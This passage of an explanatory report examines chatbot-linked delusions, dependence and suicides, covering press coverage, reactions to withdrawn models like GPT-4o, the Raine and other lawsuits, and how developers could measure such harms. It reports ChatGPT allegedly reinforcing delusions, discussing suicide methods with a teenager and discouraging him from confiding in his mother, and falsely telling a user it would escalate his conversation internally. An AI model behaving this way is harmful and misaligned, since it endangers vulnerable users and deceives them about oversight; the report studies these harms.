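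The memory feature offers another comparison because only paying subscribers had the expanded version from 10 April to 3 June. Paying users may differ from free users in many ways, so the useful measure is how much each group's rate changed after 10 April. The April model update and the news coverage reached both groups, so neither should distort the comparison much.

Researchers could test whether attention alone produced the wave of reports if OpenAI applied its present labels to conversations from 2023 and 2024, which later publicity could not have changed. OpenAI's published estimate doesn't help because Heidecke's team sampled conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. There is no comparable figure for the spring, so the public cannot tell whether the rate had risen by then or had been the same for two years.

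### What press accounts leave out

The Canadian researchers Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) carried out a rapid scoping review of the coverage, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. This kind of review quickly maps what has been published without testing whether it is true. They searched Google News for articles from November 2022 onwards, examined the first 100 results for each query, and kept 71 of 214 articles, which described 36 separate cases.

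All 71 articles in the review appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, probably because a search engine's first 100 results favour recent news. The review therefore missed the whole period in which relatives and reporters identified the pattern. This matters because the coverage had changed by the autumn. Articles from May and June were mostly about delusions, broken marriages and lost jobs. In the review, 35 of the 61 entries with a recorded outcome concerned suicide deaths and 12 concerned psychiatric hospital admissions. Of the 45 articles for which the researchers recorded whether there was legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Families can sue over a death more readily than over a divorce, and reporters can take names, documents and quotations from a legal complaint. The kinds of harm in the news therefore depended partly on how reporters learned of cases.

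These figures count articles, not people. The 61 entries cover only 36 cases, so some cases appear more than once, and a widely covered death counts for more than a hospital stay that got little attention. The figures also can't be used to estimate risk, because nobody knows how many users the 36 cases came from.

In the review by Chung and colleagues, chat logs or screenshots were the main support for 34 of the 61 entries, family testimony for eight, and a police or medical document for one. In 38 of the 71 articles the person's psychiatric history was unreported or unknown, and only four articles acknowledged any explanation other than the chatbot. Reporters worded their claims more carefully, using "alleged" in 33 of 61 entries and "caused" in five. The reviewers did not check any case against medical or court records.

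Psychiatric Times (2025) covers the months that the review missed. It reports a search of academic databases and the press for chatbot harms between November 2024 and July 2025, and calls the result "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored such harms systematically.

Several sources that seem to confirm each other draw on the same cases. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbots Allegedly Reinforced Delusional Thinking in Several Reported Users* is based on four articles, three from Futurism and one from the Times. According to The Logic, the Human Line Project referred 12 of the 19 people in a Stanford study of chat logs. Adding up the totals from newspapers, support groups and researchers would count some people two or three times.

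The label "ChatGPT psychosis" may have increased the number of reported cases. Once it appeared in headlines, families who had been through a breakdown involving a chatbot had a ready explanation. Some were probably right, but others may have applied the label to mania or a first episode of schizophrenia that would have happened anyway, and their stories would then have looked like further confirmation. Headlines that named ChatGPT would also have attracted more stories about it than about its competitors. Futurism found that nearly everyone it heard about was attached mainly to ChatGPT, but this may reflect the product's popularity and the wording of the headlines as well as any particular fault in the model.

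Evidence from before May 2025 is free of this influence. It includes the emails to OpenAI's leaders, the mother's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and the transcripts of Alexander Taylor's conversations. Taylor is the only one of these people whose medical history is public in any detail. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, which seems to weaken the case for blaming the chatbot, but he had also used ChatGPT for years without trouble until that March.

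## What users' reactions to removed models and features revealed, 2023 to 2026

Relatives often noticed delusions because the person's behaviour changed, but dependence on a chatbot can look like an ordinary habit. Someone who talks to a companion every evening may simply enjoy it or may be unable to do without it, and an observer can't tell which while the companion is available. The difference is easier to see when a company takes the companion away.

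Removals also help researchers study how losing a chatbot affects people. People normally stop using a chatbot for their own reasons, such as a new relationship or an illness, which also affect how they feel afterwards. When a company removes a model or feature, all its users lose it on the same known date, whatever their state of mind, so researchers can compare the weeks before that date with the weeks after.

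| Date | Withdrawal | Notice | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 February 2023 | Replika ends erotic chat | None | Restored on 24 March 2023 for accounts opened before 1 February |
| September 2023 | Soulmate closes | About a week | None |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Announced at the launch | Paying users regain GPT-4o within days |
| Late November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | About a month | Daily limit of two hours first |
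| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 15 days | Some versions remain available to software developers |
| 15 July 2026 | Qwen and Doubao end companion features in China | None for Qwen's users | Doubao allows three months to move characters |

### Replika and Soulmate

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and ended erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had taken part in it now replied "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described feelings of rejection and heartbreak, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

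*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Posts rose from 93 a day before the update to 374 a day after it. Positive and negative posts had been about equally common, but after the update there were 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day. The researchers found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general explain the shift.

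Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Over the same period, posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, so many of the people posting were also angry customers. The researchers read 100 posts that a program had labelled as sad and found that only 65 clearly expressed sadness, and 40 attributed it to the complete loss of the companion.

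To separate grief from disappointment, the same team asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed. On a 100-point scale, users rated how much they would mourn their Replika at 64, a favourite brand at 47 and a pet at 75. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing a favourite app, so the grief seems to be more than annoyance at a lost product. But Replika's chief executive helped recruit participants through the company's own channels, and people do not always predict their feelings well.

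Some users had left Replika for a rival called Soulmate and stayed there even after Replika restored erotic chat, according to Futurism. Soulmate closed in September 2023 with about a week's notice. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University surveyed about 60 of its users. One, Mike, told her he felt he was losing the love of his life (Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*). Others tried to recreate their companions on other apps. Soulmate's users were probably more attached than those of a typical chatbot, since it had attracted people who cared enough about a companion to change apps.

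### The two removals of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, three days after its acknowledgement about GPT-4o, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed the older model for most users. One student told Altman, the chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The protest showed that people had become attached to a general assistant as well as to companion apps. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying customers.

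Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, made on X between 6 and 14 August by only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described dependence on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Many of the rest fitted none of Lai's categories.

The share of posts expressing attachment varies with the sample. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined 150 posts and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. Because these figures cover only what people chose to write in public, they can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users were attached.

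Loss of choice was a separate grievance. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned it also referred to rights or consent, compared with 15% of other posts, but the two groups did not clearly differ in expressions of grief. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI had made the change.

Users who kept GPT-4o soon found that OpenAI had restricted it. On 27 September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through conversations on sensitive or emotional topics. This affected people who used GPT-4o for emotional support more than those who used it for work. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reported that members of a Reddit community for people with AI partners felt that their companions changed even when the model's version stayed the same.

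On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 800,000 people. The percentage understates demand because the total includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users tried to build their own versions before the removal date.

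When GPT-4o was first removed, in August 2025, it was the default, so people lost it whether or not they cared about it. Those who lost it in the second removal, in February 2026, had kept choosing it for six months, so they were likely more attached to it.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Activity peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model, and 37% of those cited trust, emotional support or the relationship. Others cited users' rights (29%) or the lack of an equivalent alternative (28%). These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the posts, and one human reader checked only its coding of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

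Protesters called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, tested this complaint and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. If that is right, users may have missed a familiar personality and a shared history more than greater empathy. However, clinical ratings may not capture what a particular user experienced as warmth.

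### Withdrawals meant to protect users

Under legal and regulatory pressure after Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then removed their access. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes the ban as a much-needed intervention that nevertheless caused harm. Researchers have had to rely mainly on Reddit, where they usually can't verify a poster's age, so they can't easily tell teenagers who lost access from adults who sympathised with them.

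Chinese companies ended companion features on 15 July 2026, when rules against services that "induce emotional dependence" took effect. Alibaba's Qwen shut its features down immediately. ByteDance's Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app, whose servers were not connected to Doubao's (Sixth Tone). This allows a rough comparison between a sudden and a gradual ending, although the two companies' users may have differed from the start.

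In both countries, the companies acted because of concern about the harm, not for commercial or technical reasons. This does not invalidate comparing the weeks before and after, because nobody selected individual users for their distress. But public arguments about safety around the time of a withdrawal may also have affected how people felt and what they posted.

### Comparing 30 withdrawals

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 withdrawals and other disruptive changes between February 2023 and May 2026. Fifteen were made for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of the 30 changes, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used programs to label each post or comment for signs of distress, then compared the trends with those on three unrelated forums, about films, mental health and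 Amazon's Alexa assistant.

After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 2% of posts showed suicidal language before a change, about 2.2% would afterwards. The 95% interval for suicidal language extends slightly below zero, so that result is less certain than the one for anxiety. The increase in stress faded over the following days.

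Changes that removed something the relationship relied on, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, had stronger effects. Relative to other changes, they raised the odds of suicidal language by about 46%. Loneliness rose more when companies provided no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations or keep the old model for a while. In an earlier experiment with similar results, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. Among those who imagined their companion becoming cold, expected mourning was 51 points if they could not switch back and 39 if they could.

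These results make it harder to infer dependence from distress alone, because users' reactions also depend on how the company handles the change. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that Replika's 2023 change produced more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health than the arrival of GPT-5. Replika's users may have been more attached, but their companions had also begun to reject them in conversation.

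The share of distressed forum posts can also rise without anyone becoming more distressed, if people who were already unhappy begin to post. Posts on the Replika forums quadrupled, so this could account for part of the increase. Do and colleagues generally included an event only if users had visibly objected to it or had lost the companion altogether, so their sample probably overstates the reaction to a typical change.

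### Other reasons to protest

A person can be upset about losing a chatbot without being dependent on it in a harmful way. Replika users expected to mourn a pet even more than their companion, and such grief is not usually taken as evidence that pets are harmful. Emotional reliance, as defined earlier, requires harm to the user's relationships, obligations or well-being, and a post about missing GPT-4o rarely gives enough information to judge this. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of altered or lost companions and found that the evidence does not establish dependence on them as a clinical disorder.

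Some users had practical reasons to object, since a person who has spent a year learning how to get good results from one model loses that work when the model disappears. Others were campaigning. About 11% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about petitions, publicity and other collective action, and the accounts averaged almost ten posts each. Among posts that made a demand, calls for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility (46%) were more common than calls to bring back GPT-4o (42%). A campaign can begin with real grief, but the number of posts is a poor measure of how many people are grieving.

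Protests can also miss people whom a chatbot was harming. Someone who had wanted to stop but couldn't may feel relieved when the company ends the service, and has little reason to post about it. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely, though most had used the assistants mainly for work. A withdrawal could also cause distress in the first week and improve a person's life by the third month. The study by Do and colleagues stopped after 14 days, too early to detect such an improvement.

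### What a company could measure

OpenAI could have learned more from GPT-4o's retirement than outsiders could learn from posts if it had withdrawn the model from randomly chosen groups on different dates. If half of the remaining users had lost it on 13 February 2026 and the other half on 13 March, OpenAI could have compared the groups during the four weeks between. News coverage and the campaign to keep the model would have reached both groups. Some people in the second group might already have been distressed because they knew they would lose the model too, which would make the measured effect too small. Such tests are feasible, since the companion app Chai has already limited the chat history that users can see as an experiment.

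Before the first date, the company would need to record how long each person used the model and whether their conversations were mostly personal or mostly about work. OpenAI labelled conversations similarly for its 2025 study of emotional use. The company could then ask volunteers about loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people before the withdrawal, a week after it and a month after it. About 1,600 respondents in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. To follow people for three months, the company would have to leave the second group with GPT-4o for that long.

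If removing a model caused lasting grief, well-being would be worse a month later, mainly among people who had used the model for personal conversation. If the model had mainly been a useful tool, the complaints would come from people who used it for work and would fade once they found a replacement. If using the model had been harmful, the sleep or social lives of people who lost it would eventually improve compared with those of people who still had it.

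OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o. OpenAI could also make a less demanding comparison of each model's users before and after its removal, to see whether GPT-4o's users reacted more strongly than people who lost a model with less of a following.

Users who left for another chatbot, as some Replika users did in 2023, would be the hardest to follow. They would disappear from the company's records just when their reaction mattered most, so before withdrawing the model, the company would need to ask users for permission to contact them later.

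## Lawsuits as a source of evidence, 2025 and 2026

A company loses track of users who switch to another chatbot or die. After a death, relatives may be the only people with a reason to read the old conversations. If they sue over what they find, their lawyers can quote the messages in a complaint, the usually public document that opens a civil lawsuit. Most screenshots in the press showed a few exchanges, but a complaint can cover months of one person's conversations.

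### Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices afterwards and found that he had confided in ChatGPT for months. "It's only by chance that the family learned of ChatGPT's role," their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told People magazine, according to CafeMom's *Parent Sue OpenAI After Teen Son Dies by Suicide* (2025). The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, 137 days after Adam's death. Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI 237 days after her son's death. Experience may explain part of the difference, because one of the firms that prepared the Raines' suit had also worked on hers.

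In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam Raine's parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by late autumn was telling it about his loneliness. In December he wrote that he found the thought of suicide calming. They allege that by March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT and that it advised him not to confide in his mother. They also say it answered his questions about suicide methods and, when he announced his intentions, suggested he seek help but continued the conversation.

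OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content, allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number flagged allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. This is a rare measurement of a harm building up in one person's conversations.

The source of the figures is less clear. The Raines present them as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time, but they filed suit before OpenAI had to hand over any records. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run Adam's messages through it themselves. In that case, the scores would show what the software could detect, but not what anyone at the company saw. The software also allegedly erred, giving a risk score of zero to the last photograph Adam sent, which showed preparations for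 his suicide.

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025, 91 days after the suit was filed. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. The Raines' filing quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which partly supports the company's claim about his earlier suicidal thoughts.

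Both sides chose their evidence. The Raines' lawyers quote many harmful replies at length but reduce one refusal to a bracketed note that ChatGPT "initially resists". OpenAI counts 100 referrals to help, but a chatbot could make that many over thousands of chats and still give dangerous answers in others. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need the full transcript, with dates, which would show whether the referrals became rarer as the conversations grew longer. OpenAI conceded on the day of the suit that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

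### Other families come forward

On 2 November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of tort lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed six product liability suits over chatbots, five against Character.AI and Google and one by the Raines against OpenAI. Four days later the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more against OpenAI in California. According to their memorandum in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of these concern people who died: Zane Shamblin, 23, Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The other three plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop delusional disorder. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints, according to Remember Who Did What, a Japanese website that tracks corporate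 misconduct.

The lawsuits over delusions came after the problem was publicly known. They were filed on 6 November 2025, six months after Rolling Stone described the pattern, three months after OpenAI acknowledged it and ten days after the company published its first count of affected users. The Wall Street Journal had already profiled Irwin, one of the plaintiffs, in July. Dependence came up in court earlier, when Setzer's mother sued in October 2024, five months before OpenAI published its studies of emotional use.

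The two firms said they were investigating dozens of other potential claimants. Several of the suits that followed in 2026 came from people who had survived:

- Paul Hebert, who founded a support group called the AI Recovery Collective, sued on 6 May over psychological harm during 2025. He alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide that he sent that year, according to Tech Observer (2026).
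- A Californian with bipolar disorder sued in July. He alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).
- Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued on 14 October, alleging that months of conversation with ChatGPT had caused psychosis. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and that Works had wanted a reliable source of information.

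The same firm helped file a suit that day over the death of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence bears this out, his case would be harder than Raine's to attribute to earlier illness. But a search for causes after a death can easily miss distress that a teenager hid.

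Publicity also reaches people who never go to court. Austin Gordon died by suicide at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. In September 2026 a former partner told his story to Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, because she wanted others to know what had happened. A reader who recognises a relative in such an account may look through that person's chats.

### The states sue

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states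 allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They treat its flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

The eight states want penalties, damages and orders that would change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied by pointing to its existing protections. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wants states to make policy for the whole industry and "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

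Eight attorneys general reached the same conclusion, but as evidence their suits amount to little more than one, because the states used the same outside lawyers and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The states also relied on whistleblowers and on admissions OpenAI had already made. Their suits add less new evidence about users than a single family's chat logs, though a state has more money and patience to press for records than most families do.

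### What the courts have made public

The courts have moved slowly. On 3 February 2026, 161 days after the Raines filed their suit, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California ordered that 12 suits, including theirs, proceed together, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported combining the cases and the Raines opposed it. During the pause, the parties still had to discuss unresolved demands for records, but they could not ask a judge to enforce them.

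| Suit | Filed | Alleged harm | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | 26 August 2025 | Suicide of a 16-year-old | On hold from 3 February 2026 until a trial judge takes over |
| Seven suits by two law firms | 6 November 2025 | Four deaths, and delusions in three survivors | On hold with the Raine suit |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother | December 2025 | Her killing by Soelberg, whose paranoia ChatGPT allegedly magnified | On hold with the Raine suit |
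| Estate of Soelberg | By March 2026 | The same killing and Soelberg's suicide | Proceeding in federal court since April 2026 |
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | Deceptive claims of safety and harm to users | Pending |
| Eight states | 14 October 2026 | Deceptive claims of safety and harm to users | Pending |

The suit by Soelberg's estate avoided the pause. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss it or wait for the state case about the same deaths. He refused because he doubted the state case would settle everything, and he accused OpenAI of misstating the law, according to Courthouse News. Because of his ruling, the first internal records about delusions may emerge in federal court.

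In discovery, each side of a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. Edelson said in 2025 that he would use it to find out how many other incidents of self-harm ChatGPT had prompted. By mid-October 2026, more than 13 months after the Raines sued, none of the harm suits appears to have brought an internal OpenAI document to public attention. Lawyers showed jurors Meta's internal documents at trial, so OpenAI's may still become public if one of these suits goes to trial.

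In March 2026 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over an executive's journal and tens of millions of ChatGPT logs to news organisations and authors in a copyright case, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. At the rate OpenAI estimated in October 2025, even ten million randomly chosen messages would include about 1,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the people reading those logs are looking for copied text, and courts commonly forbid parties to use such material outside the case.

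Florida can also obtain records through a criminal investigation, which its prosecutors opened after learning that the suspect in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University had used ChatGPT. They subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had given only factual answers, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation and Other AI Developments* (2026).

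### Which cases reach court

Five of the first eight suits against OpenAI concerned a death, although deaths are surely a small minority of the harms. Families can claim more for a death, and lawyers who pay for a case themselves need a large award to recover their costs. The family also needs the chats, which they can read if they know the person's password, as a teenager's parents might, but not if the person deleted them. Someone whose marriage broke down over a chatbot has the logs but little prospect of winning damages. The suits survivors brought in 2026 cover a wider range of harms, but mostly among people with severe illness.

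Lawyers also have reasons to make their cases look alike. To persuade the court to combine the eight suits, the two firms stressed that all involved GPT-4o and that every injury arose in or after April 2025. Because the firms chose the cases, this similarity is weaker evidence than it appears that changes to ChatGPT that month caused the wave of delusions. A lawyer building a group of similar claims might turn away a man whose delusions began in 2024 with another model. The firms' description of all eight cases also repeats a phrase from the Raines' earlier accusation that OpenAI designed "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details".

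Their summary also lists "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms to Adam Raine, although his parents' complaint describes dependence and despair but no delusion. The summary gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. Anyone using such filings to count cases of delusion would have to check the chats and medical records.

Settlements keep some evidence from becoming public. Character.AI and Google settled with several families in early 2026, before a jury could weigh the logs or experts could testify in public. The settlements may have benefited both the companies and the families, but other users' relatives lost the chance to learn what was in the companies' records.

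### What a finding on causation would establish

Under the civil standard of proof, the Raines must persuade a jury that a defect in ChatGPT was more likely than not a substantial factor in Adam's death. A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only one, so a jury could accept OpenAI's evidence that Adam had been suicidal for years and still find the company liable. A verdict for the Raines would therefore mean that ChatGPT probably contributed to Adam's death, but it wouldn't establish that he would have been safe without it.

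Proving one case would not show how common the harm is. There could be ten others among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, or 10,000. A person with bipolar disorder who became manic while using the same model would have to prove separately that the chatbot had contributed, and OpenAI could argue that the illness was the cause. Combining the cases doesn't remove this requirement, because separate juries may still try them.

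A finding that GPT-4o was defective would matter in other cases too, because everyone who used the model used the same design. Other plaintiffs would cite it, and a later court might not let OpenAI argue the point again. A verdict for OpenAI would be harder to interpret, because the verdict form might not show whether the jury decided that the design was safe or only that this plaintiff's evidence was too weak.

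The states' suits could end in large penalties without settling the medical question, because consumer protection cases are mainly about whether a company misled the public. A court could decide that OpenAI had no basis for calling ChatGPT safe for teenagers without deciding whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's delusion.

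## What developers could see, and whether privacy delayed discovery

The companies that run chatbots have the fullest record of users' conversations, and OpenAI published the first count from its own records on 27 October 2025. It estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to ChatGPT, which is about 1.2 million people if it had 800 million weekly users. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

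OpenAI's count began with a taxonomy, its term for a written guide to the features of a sensitive conversation and to good and bad replies. A classifier needs one because a novelist and a person with a delusion can type the same sentence. The attachment guide separates healthy use from emotional reliance. The mental health guide covers emergencies such as psychosis and mania, and milder signals such as isolated delusions.

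The published 0.07% figure covers only emergencies. It is unclear whether these include people who hold one firm false belief but still speak coherently and go to work, which is how many of the cases in the press began. If OpenAI left such people out, the figure understates the harm that relatives and reporters had described.

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. When they judged whether a chatbot's reply to a distressed user was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. OpenAI has published no comparable figure for how often clinicians agree that a user is unwell. That judgement is harder, and the count depends on it.

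The Pulitzer Center investigation *AI Psychosis* (16 April 2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed how it defines or detects AI-associated delusions. Even members of the company's eight-person Expert Council on Well-Being and AI did not know how it had arrived at its figure. OpenAI has said that its estimates are uncertain and may change significantly. Without the method, outsiders can't repeat the count or do the same for another company's chatbot.

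### Why most alarms would be false

OpenAI compared its problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in one week and 700 of them, or 0.07%, show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier catches 90% of those 700 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These error rates are hypothetical because OpenAI has not published its own.

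| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Users without signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| All users | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the classifier's 10,623 flags, about 6%, are correct. Among 800 million users, it would flag about 8.5 million people a week. If each reviewer could assess 100 people a day, five days a week, the company would need about 17,000 reviewers.

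A second classifier could check the flagged users. With the same error rates, it would leave 567 true cases and about 100 false ones, so 85% of the remaining flags would be correct. But this holds only if the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Both would probably misclassify a user who writes convincing first-person fiction.

Raw flags also overstate the rate, giving 1.06%, which is 15 times the true figure. A company can subtract the false alarms if it knows how often they occur, but the result is very sensitive to that number. If it believed that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.95% of healthy users, when it actually flagged 1%, its corrected estimate would be 0.13% instead of 0.07%. If it believed the classifier wrongly flagged 1.05%, the estimate would be 0.01%. OpenAI similarly warned that for such rare events, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

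False alarms are a much smaller obstacle to noticing a pattern. If clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 flagged users chosen at random, they could expect to find about 59 true cases, enough to see a chatbot agreeing with delusions and describe how it happens. The rarity of psychosis helps explain why a company struggles to reach each person in danger, but it does much less to explain why OpenAI had no count before October 2025.

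### Who was reading conversations

OpenAI employs people to read flagged conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it had to review. Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

OpenAI's instructions to reviewers also determine what they find. In August 2025 OpenAI said it sent the conversations of users who were planning to harm others to a small team that was trained on its usage policies and could ban accounts. According to The Decoder, staff debated alerting the Canadian police about one such user's violent ChatGPT conversations months before 10 February 2026, when the user died at the scene of a shooting in which eight people were killed. Victims allege in lawsuits that OpenAI knew of the plan and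 decided not to warn the authorities, according to Mother Jones (2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing over the earlier shooting at Florida State University and says it gave police the suspect's account after that attack.

The Canadian case shows that staff could identify a dangerous user among hundreds of millions when the company was searching for violence. In spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching for distress, so reviewers would have had no queue for conversations showing a delusional spiral. Even when a company does search, a warning may not reach anyone who can act on it. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of such a failure in October 2026.

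A much larger group reads conversations to rate the chatbot's replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed on 14 September 2026 that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. Internal documents showed that the contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed that it also uses human review.

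Cox's article shows that OpenAI accepts human reading of private conversations to improve its product, though it does not establish what contractors were reading in spring 2025. A contractor who rates the replies in one conversation would still have trouble noticing a slow change, because the next conversation on the list belongs to someone else. European law does not rule out such reading simply because users don't expect it. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, points to a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court that the company collecting the data must inform users.

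Some users sent OpenAI their conversations. Allan Brooks, the Canadian who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough, wrote to its support staff repeatedly in 2025, describing the psychological harm and enclosing excerpts. According to Fortune (2025), the replies were largely generic, including advice on personalisation settings, and nobody passed the case to the safety team.

Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's transcripts with his permission. When Brooks told ChatGPT that someone should report the conversation to OpenAI, it falsely said that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and that his distress had automatically triggered a serious internal alert. Brooks could easily have concluded that he had already reported the problem. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly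 flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts. OpenAI therefore had tools that could detect the harm, although this doesn't show that anyone there saw a warning at the time.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a similar weakness in the handling of complaints. Its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* concerns reports of harmful content, including diet advice for people with eating disorders. Twenty reports are a small sample, but together with Brooks's case they suggest that OpenAI was neglecting evidence that raised no privacy problem, since the senders wanted someone to read it.

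### What a developer can see in each kind of service

OpenAI could have looked for these harms because an ordinary ChatGPT account leaves a readable record of conversations on its servers. Other ways of using a language model leave much less of a record.

| How someone uses the model | Who holds the conversations | What the model's developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
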